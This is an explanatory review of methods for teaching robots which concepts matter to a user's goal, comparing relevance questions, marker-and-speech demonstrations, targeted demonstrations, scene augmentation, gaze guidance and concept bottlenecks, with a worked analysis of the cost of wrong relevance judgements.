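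Feature queries can also supplement comparisons between two runs, which are easy to answer but give the robot little information. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) therefore add questions about features and treat answers to both kinds of question as observations about the reward the person wants.

Suppose one run passes a laptop at a distance 20 centimetres greater than the other and takes 5 seconds longer, and the person prefers it. If *w<sub>d</sub>* is the weight on distance and *w<sub>t</sub>* the weight on time, the preference implies only that

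20*w<sub>d</sub>* + 5*w<sub>t</sub>* > 0.

Someone who worries about the laptop and someone who just likes slow robots would both give this answer. If the person adds that distance was the reason, *w<sub>d</sub>* must be positive, which rules out someone who likes slow robots but doesn't care about the laptop.

Peng, Sun and colleagues likewise ask people which example is better and which of its features are preferable. Their method also covers people who do not specify which features matter to them. They report that it learns accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than learning only from choices between examples. They tested it on linear bandits, problems in which each choice does not affect later ones and the reward is a weighted sum of features, so the tests did not involve the long sequences of actions that a robot carries out.

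### Listing everything that matters

In a pilot study, Peng and colleagues tested whether users could list every relevant concept before the robot starts. Five people each did five tasks in VIMA, the simulated tabletop domain, without counterfactual demonstrations. An answer was correct if it contained the true task-relevant concepts. None of the five did better than chance. This is a poor result even for such a small group, because a guess would be right only one time in 16 if guessing means choosing any combination of the shapes and colours of two objects.

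Two participants listed too many concepts. For the task "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the shapes of the two objects were relevant, since shape is what makes one a flower and the other a pan, but these participants also listed the colours. They explained that they were not sure how the concepts would affect the robot's behaviour, so they included everything. They were therefore partly answering a question about the policy, although they had been asked what the goal required.

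The other three listed too few concepts. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the destination's colour but left out its shape. They probably would not have accepted a blue bowl, but they saw only a pan and nothing prompted them to consider an alternative.

DFA's question makes both errors less likely because it names one concept and shows a change in it. A user who sees the robot put the object on a blue bowl doesn't have to imagine the bowl. A user who is unsure what affects the policy can leave that to the search and consider only the goal. The user also doesn't have to list every concept that matters. But the question covers only the concept that caused this failure, so the robot learns nothing about other concepts the user cares about until they cause failures of their own.

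### Recognising a concept that matters

In DFA's main study, participants named the cause of the failure and also judged whether the concept mattered to the goal. When it did, they correctly rejected the counterfactual as invalid for that goal 79 percent of the time. For instance, if the goal was to go to the blue object, they had to reject a run in which the object was red.

Each of the 20 participants had eight tasks with a changed object or a new distractor, and the concept mattered in half of them. The 79 percent is therefore out of about 80 answers, of which about 17 were wrong. If used for training, each wrong answer would teach the robot to ignore something the user cares about.

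Peng and colleagues do not report accuracy for irrelevant concepts. Without it, the 79 percent accuracy on relevant concepts means little, because a participant who called every concept relevant would score 100 percent on them. The researchers report that answers differed significantly between relevant and irrelevant concepts (p < .001), which shows that people were not giving the same answer every time. But if the answers formed about 80 independent pairs, the difference would have been that significant even if people had wrongly rejected half of the irrelevant changes.

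The researchers also assigned the goals, in sentences such as "go to the yellow goal" or "go to any goal", so participants were not judging by their own. The first sentence names a colour, so a careful reader could work out that colour mattered without having any preference about it. The 79 percent measures how well people apply a stated goal. That could be too high for real use, because an owner at home has no such sentence to consult and may never have thought about whether a glass mug counts as a mug. It could also be too low, since people may find it easier to judge by their own goals than by assigned ones.

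Some of the errors may have come from the wording. One assigned goal in the paper is "go to the goal, ignore the red distractor". The correct answer was that the distractor mattered, because it blocked the way, but a participant could reasonably have taken "ignore" to mean that it was irrelevant.

### Marking what matters during the demonstration

CIVIL, the method of Dai and colleagues, collects information about which objects matter before anything fails. The teacher attaches small printed markers to those objects and says things like "pick up the cup" while demonstrating. A camera tracks the markers' positions. A speech recogniser transcribes the words, and a vision model finds the objects the teacher mentioned and draws a box around each.

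Training has two phases. In the first, the program blacks out everything outside the boxes in each image *y* to produce a masked image *y*′. An encoder *f* turns the masked image and the robot's joint state *x* into a short list of features, and the policy learns to imitate the teacher using these features. Some of the features are also trained to reproduce the marker positions, so the encoder learns where the marked objects are. The remaining features can capture information other than position, such as whether a light is on.

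At home there will be no markers, speech or boxes. In the second phase, the program therefore freezes the encoder and trains another network, *c*, to get the same features from the ordinary image by minimising

Σ ‖*f*(*x*, *y*′) − *c*(*x*, *y*)‖².

The new network receives an image of the bowl beside the cup, but has to produce the features that the encoder produced from an image that doesn't show the bowl. The program also paints the markers out of the training images so that the robot doesn't come to depend on them.

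Dai and colleagues first tested CIVIL in simulation. An expert specified the relevant objects, and the simulator provided their exact positions. In one task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right of the table in training. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle of the table, while every other method succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. In another task, where a light determined whether the robot should open a drawer or move a sliding door, ordinary imitation learning did surprisingly well.

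They then used a real robot arm and planted spurious cues in its training. For example, a can of tomatoes was always present when the robot learned to stir vegetables, a bottle of sauce was present when it learned to scoop meat, and a yellow cup always stood behind the button it learned to press. In testing, the cues no longer matched the task. CIVIL did significantly better than the two alternatives in all four tasks.

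One of the alternatives, Task-VIOLA, also received segmented images of the relevant objects, but it succeeded in less than 15 percent of runs on every task. Dai and colleagues suggest that it failed partly because it still used the whole image alongside the marked objects, and partly because it had to find those objects again while the robot was moving. Correct information about relevance evidently helps a robot little if it can still attend to everything else or loses track of the objects.

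### What the teachers in CIVIL's study contributed

Ten university students then taught the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach with markers and speech, and five minutes by demonstration alone. They gave about 9 demonstrations with the markers and about 11 without. The researchers pooled everyone's data and trained each method on a sample representing seven minutes of teaching. CIVIL brought the cup to the machine in more than 77 percent of test runs, compared with about 40 percent for ordinary imitation learning. These figures come from nine scenes and three rounds of training, or 27 runs per method.

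Although the cup always started in the same place, the robot failed to pick it up in 48 percent of runs with ordinary imitation and 15 percent with CIVIL. Clutter may have confused the ordinary policy. But CIVIL's markers also provided precise positions during training, and Dai and colleagues credit them with making the robot more accurate, so the advantage didn't come only from identifying the relevant objects. A person who only named those objects might have helped less. The study didn't measure how often teachers marked or named the wrong things.

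Participants rated the markers and speech as intuitive and easy to combine with demonstrating, with scores significantly above the middle of the scale. Dai and colleagues say this supports their hypothesis that CIVIL is as intuitive and seamless as ordinary demonstration, but they did not compare these ratings with ratings of ordinary demonstration. Eight of the ten participants had also interacted with robots before.

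In CIVIL, any object the teacher doesn't mark or mention counts as irrelevant, and the program blacks it out. Dai and colleagues recognise that a teacher could forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one, and suggest that the robot could remind people as they teach. In DFA's pilot, three of the five participants left out things that mattered, which gives some reason for concern.

Like an attention mask, a box also can't separate an object's material from its colour and shape. A person therefore can't use a box around the mug to show the robot that it should ignore the fact that the mug is glass.

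### When the demonstrations vary

A robot could also look in the demonstrations for signs that a person doesn't care about something. If a person carries a cup past a laptop at very different distances each time, perhaps the distance doesn't matter to them. But they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright and not noticed the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) for such cases. ASQ deals with features of the reward in general, such as distances and angles, rather than visual concepts in particular.

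In their model, each feature *φ<sub>i</sub>* of a run *τ* has a weight *θ<sub>i</sub>* for how much the person cares about it, and a number *β<sub>i</sub>* for how consistently the demonstrations attend to it. The probability that the person demonstrates *τ* is

*P*(*τ* | *θ*, *β*) ∝ exp(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *β<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>*(*τ*)).

Only the product *β<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>i</sub>* appears in the formula. It is zero if the person doesn't care about the laptop, or if they care but pay no attention to it. Both people would produce the same kinds of demonstrations, so we cannot tell them apart by collecting more demonstrations in the same way.

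ASQ first identifies which features to ask about. Suppose four demonstrations pass the laptop at 15, 40, 22 and 55 centimetres and tilt the cup by 2, 3, 2 and 3 degrees. The variances are 326 and 0.33, but they can't be compared directly because their units differ. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to each feature and others who ignore it, and record the variances each group produces. If a variance of 326 is ten times as likely among demonstrators who ignore the laptop as among those who attend to it, and both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this person was ignoring it is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

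The full method considers every possible set *H* of neglected features at once:

*P*(*H* | *σ*²) ∝ *P*(*H*) Π<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*σ<sub>i</sub>*² | *o<sub>i</sub>*),

where *σ<sub>i</sub>*² is the variance of feature *i*, and *o<sub>i</sub>* is 0 if the feature belongs to *H* and 1 otherwise. The most probable set determines what the robot asks about. In the experiments with irrelevant objects on the table, a language model first removed features that a typical person would not care about.

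This test can miss a concept that never varied. No mug in the factory was glass, so that feature had zero variance, which under this test would normally indicate that the demonstrator was controlling it carefully. Merker and colleagues include features that stay constant in training among the causes of the problem, but their test is designed to detect high variance.

### Naming the feature and asking for another demonstration

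After choosing a feature, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. Merker and colleagues then fit the reward to all the demonstrations. For the named feature, they weight the new demonstrations heavily and the original ones lightly, and they reverse these weights for the other features.

With simulated teachers, this method recovered the reward better than asking about random features, and almost as well as asking about the features the teachers had actually neglected. When the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, there was little room for improvement, because the demonstrations already led to a good reward.

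The team then ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways: without guidance, after a rollout showing what it would do, or after an explanation that named the neglected feature. Each participant used all three and gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The neglected feature was the distance to people in one task and to the laptop in the other.

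| | No guidance | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The gain with an explanation was about 2 percent of the reward scale, which covers the full range of the test movements. This was significantly better than the results in the other two conditions, but most of the difference came from how the researchers weighted the data. They applied the special weights only after an explanation, because only then did they have reason to assume that the person was attending to the named feature. With ordinary weights, the demonstrations given after an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions received the special weights, the differences were no longer significant. With 12 people, a smaller real difference could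 easily have gone undetected.

The explanation did change what people did, and nearly all participants reported emphasising the feature it named. After a rollout, they often misidentified the feature the robot had trouble with, which fits DFA's finding that people struggle to diagnose a policy from its behaviour alone. But the explanation did not significantly reduce workload, and as many people preferred the rollout as preferred the explanation. One participant who liked the rollout found it easier to make a small correction to a path the robot had already shown.

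Focusing on one feature also made people less consistent about the others. In the task where the robot asked about distance to people, the spread in distance to the laptop was 3.36 times as large as without guidance, and the cup's tilt also varied more. The researchers had partly asked for this, since they told participants to focus only on what the robot did not understand. Such demonstrations are therefore a poor guide to the features the robot did not name, which is why the weighting matters so much.

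Even the feature named in the question varied more between participants. When asked about distance to the laptop, some thought they should show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. The robot had named the feature without specifying what information about it was needed. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

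The study did not test whether ASQ can recognise when a person doesn't care about a feature. Participants heard all four goals at the start and again before each condition, so they knew that every feature mattered, and the explanation always named the right feature. In real use, a person who doesn't care about the laptop may still steer carefully around it because the robot has just asked about it, and the robot would then learn a preference that its own question had created. Merker and colleagues leave for future work the simpler step of first asking whether the feature matters.

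### What each kind of answer can express

No study has compared these formats on the same task, so their success rates don't show which is best. The formats clearly differ in what they let a person communicate.

| Format | What the person provides | What it can express | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance question, as in DFA | A yes or no about a named concept | Mugs of every material are acceptable. | If material matters, which materials are acceptable |
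| Comparison with a reason | A preferred run and the feature that decided it | More distance from the laptop is better. | How much distance is enough |
| Markers and speech, as in CIVIL | The objects that matter | The cup matters and the bowl does not. | Which properties of the cup matter |
| Targeted demonstration, as in ASQ | New movements | This is how far to stay from the laptop. | Whether the person cares or is only complying |

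DFA's question is the most direct for the owner of the glass mug, because it can separate the mug's material from the mug itself. It suits the first owner, who answers that material does not matter. The owner who regards the glass object as a cup would answer that material matters, and the robot would still not know whether a metal mug is acceptable. A follow-up value test such as "Can it be metal?" would settle that, and answer times from Cakmak and Thomaz's study suggest it would take a few seconds.

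A teacher who speaks during a demonstration can mention each object when it matters. This helps when the relevant objects change during a run, as in Chavan and colleagues' pick-and-place tasks.

None of the four handles conditional preferences well. An owner might accept a glass mug for water but want a ceramic one for coffee. This owner could truthfully say that whether material matters depends on the drink, but DFA accepts only yes or no. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend building robots that can interpret answers like "sometimes", because participants often left out conditions they had in mind.

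## How does the answer change the policy?

Suppose the first owner answers that the mug's material doesn't matter. DFA already has a demonstration of the owner fetching the glass mug from the diagnosis step. Its scene editor makes a copy of this demonstration for each material on the list, changing the mug's material in every frame and leaving the recorded actions unchanged. Peng and colleagues then fine-tune the policy on the original and the copies, so that it learns to output the same actions for all of them. If the policy still fails, the procedure starts again with another demonstration.

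The copies are needed because fine-tuning on the demonstration alone can correct the policy's behaviour in the failed scene without teaching it to ignore material. In the earlier linear example, the gripper moved to *u* = *w<sub>c</sub>c* + *w<sub>m</sub>m*, where *c* was the mug's position in centimetres and *m* was 1 for glass. The policy left the factory with *w<sub>c</sub>* = 1 and *w<sub>m</sub>* = −8. The owner then demonstrates a reach to a glass mug at 20 cm.

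| Fine-tuned on | Weights (*w<sub>c</sub>*, *w<sub>m</sub>*) | Glass mug at 20 | Ceramic mug at 20 | Glass mug at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (1, −8) | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| The demonstration alone | (1.40, −7.98) | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| The demonstration and a ceramic copy | (1, 0) | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The position input is 20 and the glass input is only 1, so gradient descent puts nearly all of the correction on the position weight, which is the wrong one. The robot now reaches the glass mug at 20 but overshoots a ceramic one by eight centimetres. Adding the ceramic copy leaves (1, 0) as the only solution. Mixing in the factory's demonstrations would have the same effect in this example, but DFA's fine-tuning set contains only the new demonstration and its copies.

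An object in VIMA can have any of 81 colours, so if one object's colour is irrelevant, one demonstration yields 81 versions, including the original, with no further work from the user. If the colours of two objects are irrelevant, it yields 81², or 6,561.

Without the user's answer, a program would have to guess what to change in the scene. Only 80 of the 432 single edits in VIMA change the colour of a given object, so 80 edits chosen at random would include about 15 of them. Changing the shapes and colours of all four objects in every combination would take about 30 trillion scenes, and would also change things that matter to the task. If the instruction is to put an object on the bowl, a random change to the bowl's shape would usually replace it with something else, but the recorded actions would still put the object there.

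### When the same actions stop being right

The method assumes that the recorded actions are still correct after the edit. This holds for the glass mug, which is similar in size and shape to the ceramic ones. But a user who says that shape doesn't matter may not have considered what the gripper has to do. If the editor turned a tall mug into a shallow bowl, the recorded actions would close the gripper above the rim, and a robot trained on the edited copy would learn to miss the bowl.

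DFA's experiments probably test this assumption only weakly. In VIMA, the policy chooses only where to pick up an object and where to put it down, so it doesn't need a different finger position for each of the 29 shapes.

Edits to the background are safer. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) keep the pixels of the robot and the task objects and replace either the surroundings or the table surface. A language model selects which objects to keep based on the task description. They fine-tuned π<sub>0.5</sub> on three real tasks, such as placing a cup on a saucer, and then replaced half of the training data with edited demonstrations. Success rose from 18.0 to 45.3 percent with unfamiliar objects on the table, from 50.7 to 67.3 percent on a steel table surface, and from 66.7 to 76.7 percent in the original setting.

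Each figure comes from 150 runs but only one trained policy per task, so some of the difference could be chance variation in training. In a separate comparison, Tandon and colleagues filled the unprotected parts of the image with crude visual noise. With unfamiliar objects present, this did about as well as RoboEngine, an existing method that generates new backgrounds (52.0 against 53.3 percent). Their full method reached 66.0 percent, but it used more augmented data. Realistic scenery may therefore matter less than varying the right part of the image.

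This method also never changes the mug, because it protects the task objects, so it would not fix the robot's problem with glass. *Pose6DAug* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes successful demonstrations with familiar objects and replaces those objects with the one the policy fails on. For the glass mug, it would turn the factory's ceramic mugs into glass ones, without asking the owner for a demonstration. The program builds a three-dimensional model of the new object, moves it with the gripper once the gripper has closed, and draws it from every camera's viewpoint.

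A replacement bottle can be too tall or too short for the recorded grasp, so Lee and colleagues stretch or shrink it until the grasp fits. The resulting demonstration is physically plausible, but the real bottle is a different height and may still need a different movement.

In simulation, the method raised success to 22.8 percent on objects with which the original policy had never succeeded, compared with 16.4 percent for editing each camera's video separately and 15.8 percent for MimicGen, which adapts the movements and keeps those that work in simulation. In a test on eight especially hard objects, the method recovered all but a syrup bottle, which MimicGen did recover. One bottle is weak evidence, but it is the kind of case where one would expect new movements to help.

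Other methods change the actions along with the scene. *RoCoDA* (2024) keeps the actions the same for edits that shouldn't affect them, but when an object's position or orientation changes, it transforms the actions to match. For example, if the mug moves ten centimetres to the left, the reach shifts by the same amount. *RoboRecast* (2026) adapts demonstrations to objects with different geometry, including mugs that the robot has to put in a drawer. DFA could use such methods when an owner doesn't care about a mug's shape but the gripper has to adjust to it.

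### What DFA's fine-tuning comparison measured

Peng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing what to repaint, using only failures caused by irrelevant concepts. They tested each fine-tuned policy on ten sampled tasks.

| Condition | What the program repainted |
|---|---|
| No human feedback | Concepts chosen at random |
| People who saw only the failed run | The right concept as often as these people had named it, otherwise a random choice |
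| People who also saw a counterfactual | The same, with these people's higher accuracy |
| Oracle | Always the right concept |

They report that more accurate feedback led to more efficient fine-tuning, but show the sizes of the differences only in a chart.

Human feedback entered the comparison only as accuracy rates from the user study. No participant named a concept, judged its relevance and then received a policy retrained on those answers. If *p* is the accuracy, the expected performance is

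*J*(*p*) = *p* *J*<sub>right</sub> + (1 − *p*) *J*<sub>random</sub>,

where *J*<sub>right</sub> and *J*<sub>random</sub> are the results of repainting the right concept and a random one. Suppose these are 90 and 50 percent. People who are right half the time would then get 70 percent, and people who are right 80 percent of the time would get 82.

Because the user study had already found higher accuracy with counterfactuals, the design ensured that the counterfactual condition would do better than the other human condition, as long as repainting the right concept works better than repainting a random one. The comparison therefore adds only the size of that advantage. It doesn't test whether people's real mistakes do as much damage as random ones, and real mistakes probably have a pattern, such as blaming whatever the robot hit.

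The accuracy rates also measure how often people named the cause, not how often they judged its relevance correctly. Every concept in the comparison was irrelevant, so nobody could cause harm by dismissing one that mattered. No condition tested fine-tuning on extra demonstrations without augmentation, the alternative that DFA is meant to spare the user.

### Steering attention with a person's gaze

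A person's judgement of what matters can also shape the policy directly, without edited copies. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) records where demonstrators look and trains the policy to respond most strongly to the same parts of the image. It turns the gaze into a mask *g* that is bright where the person is looking, with fainter patches where they looked just before and just after. The fainter patches are included because people remember what they have seen and tend to look at things that are about to matter.

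The training loss is

*L* = *L*<sub>imitation</sub> + *λ* · (1/*M*) ‖*φ*(*ψ*(*o*)) − *g*‖².

Here *ψ*(*o*) is the activity in the last layer that processes the image *o*, *φ* converts that activity into a map of where it is strongest, and *M* is the number of pixels. *λ* sets the weight of matching the gaze relative to matching the actions.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues justify this with a short proof. If spurious cues don't affect where people look, and the policy's features contain nothing beyond the gaze map, then spurious cues can't affect the policy. But such a policy would have information about where to look and little else, so they add the gaze term to the imitation loss instead of strictly limiting the features to the gaze map. They acknowledge that spurious cues can distract even experts.

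They tested GABRIL on 15 Atari games, each in its normal version and in one that shows the previous action on the screen, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. The table also includes OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training and uses no gaze, and GMD, which uses gaze in both training and play.

| Method | Normal games | Previous action shown |
|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | 13.0 | 27.1 |
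| OREO | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| GMD | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| GMD with GABRIL | 22.7 | 32.7 |

*Average gain over ordinary imitation learning, in percent.*

Gaze helped most when the screen showed the previous action, a planted cue that the policy had to ignore. In the normal games, GABRIL did no better on average than hiding objects at random. The paper's headline figure of 179 percent compares GABRIL's gain with the gains of other methods, so it doesn't mean that scores nearly tripled. Gaze didn't fully undo the damage from the cue in 11 of the 15 games, where GABRIL with the cue still scored lower than ordinary imitation without it. In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on ordinary imitation by 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent on new ones.

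*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to π<sub>0.5</sub> on a real two-armed robot. Across 18 tasks, the success rate rose from 48.1 to 58.6 percent, with gains of 11.0 points in ordinary trials and 10.0 points in trials with moved objects, altered appearances or new distractors. These similar gains suggest that gaze made the policy better at the tasks in general, rather than specifically less dependent on spurious cues.

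Putting too much weight on gaze lowers the policy's success rate. On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues measured an average success rate of 59.5 percent without gaze, 73.5 percent with a gaze weight of *λ* = 0.001, 58.0 percent with *λ* = 0.01 and 38.0 percent with *λ* = 10. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also reports that a weak bias towards human gaze worked best.

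Like an attention mask or a box, gaze can't separate a mug's material from the mug itself. *ActGaze* (2026) found a related limit in a task with toy bricks. With extra bricks around the target, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs without gaze guidance and 15 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Under strong lighting, which changed the target's appearance, both policies succeeded in 11.

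### Blurring what a person leaves unmarked

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes EXPAND, a method that edits whatever people don't mark as relevant. The agent learns by trial and error. Every few rounds, a person watches a recording, labels actions as good or bad, and marks the relevant objects. Software can find and track the objects, so the person mostly has to deselect the irrelevant ones.

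The program then makes several copies of each labelled image and blurs everything outside the marked boxes, using a different amount of blur for each copy. It applies the person's label to the copies too, and adds a penalty for any difference between *Q*(*s*, *a*) and *Q*(*s̃*, *a*), the values that the agent assigns to action *a* in the original and blurred images. DFA's repainting uses the same principle, but with concepts instead of regions. CIVIL also works with regions, blacking out unmarked objects.

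In Pong and a simple taxi game, EXPAND learned to play nearly optimally with 35 percent fewer samples. In the driving game Enduro, it passed a score of 60 after 80,000 samples, while an earlier method that used only good-or-bad labels needed 120,000. EXPAND had no advantage over labels alone in Montezuma's Revenge. Blurring or cropping the whole image regardless of what mattered didn't help, and in some games made the agent worse.

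Guan and colleagues also tried training the agent's attention to match the marked regions, but this failed in all five games. They suspect the attention target conflicted with pursuing reward. GABRIL may have succeeded with a similar idea partly because it uses imitation learning, where the agent always has the demonstrator's actions to copy.

Most of these results come from experiments in which a program simulated the human trainer, taking its good-or-bad labels from an already trained agent and marking objects by fixed rules. Human trainers took part only in Enduro, for at most 30 minutes in each of three runs per method. EXPAND significantly outperformed labels alone there as well, and marking objects took little time. The trainers gave an average of 2,026 labels with markings, compared with 2,405 without.

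### Removing the concept from the policy's input

In Pong, Guan and colleagues' program marked the ball and both paddles as relevant. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that the opponent's paddle can be a spurious cue. In the agents they built, one component turns the pixels into a list of objects and their properties, another calculates relations such as distances and speeds, and a decision tree picks an action from these numbers. The list is a bottleneck because the tree can use only what is on it. A person can read the tree and delete entries from the list.

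The Pong agent's tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the paddle and the ball. Following the opponent therefore works almost as well as following the ball. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle more reliable to follow.

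The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the bottleneck agents and ordinary deep networks. Saliency maps of the ordinary networks had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that aims past its opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list and trained the agent again. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or invisible. In the normal game, it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the agent trained with the opponent on the list. Removing the opponent therefore did not hurt normal performance, and the problem could not have been found from normal scores alone.

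Deleting an entry gives a stronger guarantee than augmentation. A policy trained on repainted mugs may still respond slightly to glass, but a decision tree without an entry for material can't respond to material directly, though glass could still affect it if, for example, transparency caused the first component to misjudge the mug's position. In the Atari experiments, the researchers got the object list almost without error from the game's memory, and a household robot has no such source. When they added position errors and a 5 percent chance of missing each object, a neural-network version of the agent still learned about as well in every game but one.

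The researchers themselves chose which concepts to remove, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary users could do so. The right choice may also depend on the opponent. The agent can win without using the position of the opponent's paddle, by playing steep shots that are hard to return, but it might need that information against a cleverer opponent.

### When the answer is that it matters

If the user says the concept matters, DFA makes no copies, so the fine-tuning set contains only the one demonstration. The policy may then end up like the one in the second row of the linear example, which is correct in the failed scene but worse elsewhere.

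The owner who regards the glass object as a cup has to show the robot that what to fetch depends on the material. If the owner only demonstrates leaving the glass on the shelf, the robot could learn to fetch nothing from that shelf. The owner also needs to demonstrate fetching a ceramic mug from the same place, so that the two scenes differ only in material.

Augmentation can still produce more training examples from these demonstrations by changing whatever the owner has said is irrelevant, such as the colour of the table. If the owner has said, in answer to a follow-up question, that ceramic and metal are acceptable but glass is not, the program can also turn the ceramic mug into a metal one and keep the actions.

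When a policy is pursuing the wrong goal, an agent that learns from rewards needs a different reward. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tended to stay there and punch. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, and their agents then completed the level.

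## What happens when a relevance judgement is wrong?

Suppose another owner of the factory robot has one glass mug and several ceramic ones, and wants only the glass one. The robot crashes, the owner demonstrates fetching the glass mug, and the search traces the crash to the mug's material. If the owner then mistakenly says that material doesn't matter, DFA makes copies of the demonstration that replace the glass mug with ceramic and metal ones but keep the same actions. The retrained robot treats all mugs alike. It no longer crashes and its grip is sound, but it may well bring a ceramic mug if one is easier to reach.

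If the owner who regards the glass object as a cup makes the same mistake, the robot learns not to fetch any mugs from that shelf. This owner demonstrates leaving the glass there, so the copies show the robot leaving ceramic and metal mugs there too.

A wrong "irrelevant" is also hard to trace afterwards, because DFA's search can't detect a concept that the policy ignores.

The opposite error leaves the policy brittle. An owner who wants all mugs handled alike might say that material matters, perhaps because glass breaks easily. DFA then makes no copies and fine-tunes on the single demonstration. The robot may crash again when it encounters a wooden mug, and the owner has to give another demonstration. This is a minor problem with a handful of materials, but covering VIMA's 81 colours could take dozens of demonstrations. Each crash is easy to notice, though, and prompts the relevance question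 again, so the owner can correct the answer.

Designers can make the first error before any user gives input. *RoboBERT* (2025), a model for robot manipulation, trains on images with randomly shifted colours, on the grounds that edges, shapes and textures carry more task-relevant information than colour. Dai and colleagues say such training can confuse a robot whose user wants objects of a specific colour, but they did not test this.

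### Whether to act on one answer

Whether to retrain after an "irrelevant" depends on how often that answer is wrong and on what each error costs. The numbers that follow are an illustration. Assume that half of the concepts that cause failures matter to the user. People call a concept irrelevant in 21 percent of the cases where it matters, which follows from the 79 percent accuracy in DFA's study, and in 90 percent of the cases where it doesn't. The 90 percent is a guess, because Peng and colleagues report no figure for irrelevant concepts. After one "irrelevant", the chance that the concept matters after all is

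(0.5 × 0.21) / (0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.19.

Suppose an unnecessary extra demonstration has a loss of 1, and wrongly ignoring a concept has a loss of 10. Augmenting incurs the loss of 10 if the concept matters, while not augmenting incurs the loss of 1 if it doesn't. If the chance that the concept matters is 18.9%, the expected loss is 1.89 for augmenting and 0.81 for not augmenting. Asking for another demonstration is therefore better, even though the person is probably right that the concept is irrelevant. With these losses, augmenting is better only if the chance that the concept matters is below one in eleven.

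A second, independent "irrelevant" lowers that chance to 5 percent. Augmenting then has an expected cost of 0.52, against 0.95 for not augmenting.

On the same figures, never augmenting would give an average loss of 0.50 per failure. Augmenting after every "irrelevant" judgement would give 1.10, which is worse than not asking at all. Augmenting only after two independent "irrelevant" judgements would give 0.32, not counting the time people spend answering.

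The guess of 90 percent has little effect on the decision. Even if people always recognised irrelevant concepts, the expected loss after one answer would be 1.74 demonstrations for ignoring the concept and 0.83 for keeping it. The other two assumptions matter more, because one answer is enough if the loss from wrongly ignoring a concept is less than about 4.3 demonstrations, or if fewer than 30 percent of the concepts matter. The ratio of ten to one could easily be too high for VIMA's colours, where a policy that stays brittle may need many more demonstrations, and too low for a robot that hands out medicine by the colour of the label.

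### Asking the same person again

How much a second answer helps depends on how independent it is of the first. In the table, people repeat a correct "irrelevant" answer 90 percent of the time, and only the chance that they repeat a wrong one varies.

| Chance of repeating a wrong "irrelevant" | Chance that the concept matters after two | Expected cost of augmenting | Expected cost of not augmenting |
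|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (independent) | 5% | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 11% | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 19% | 1.89 | 0.81 |

In the bottom row, people repeat their first answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, so the second answer adds no information. Augmenting becomes the better choice only if the chance of repeating a mistake is below about 39 percent.

For most mistakes, a wrong first answer probably makes a wrong second answer more likely, because whatever caused the first is usually still there. The participants in DFA's pilot who overlooked the pan's shape would probably have overlooked it again if asked a second time. Someone who misreads a question is likely to misread it the same way again, and people also remember their first answer and may want to be consistent.

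After the owner says that material doesn't matter, asking a different kind of question should help more than repeating the first one. The robot could show a ceramic mug in place of the glass one and ask whether it should fetch that one. The owner might still answer wrongly, but would no longer have to imagine the alternative.

Asking someone else makes the mistakes more independent, but that person may have a different goal in mind. The owner's partner, for example, may say that material doesn't matter, which could be true for the partner's goal but not the owner's.

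### Policies that ignore too much

Researchers have studied the effects of wrong invariance mostly in image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail. It can be too sensitive, changing its output when the true class stays the same, or too invariant, keeping the same output when the true class changes. A robot policy is too sensitive if it relies on a spurious cue and too invariant if it ignores a task-relevant concept.

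Jacobsen and colleagues looked for excessive invariance by building a classifier that can also run backwards, from its final numbers to an image. Some of those numbers decide the class, and the rest have no effect on it. They combined the deciding numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. An ordinary network, ResNet152, failed in much the same way under a related attack.

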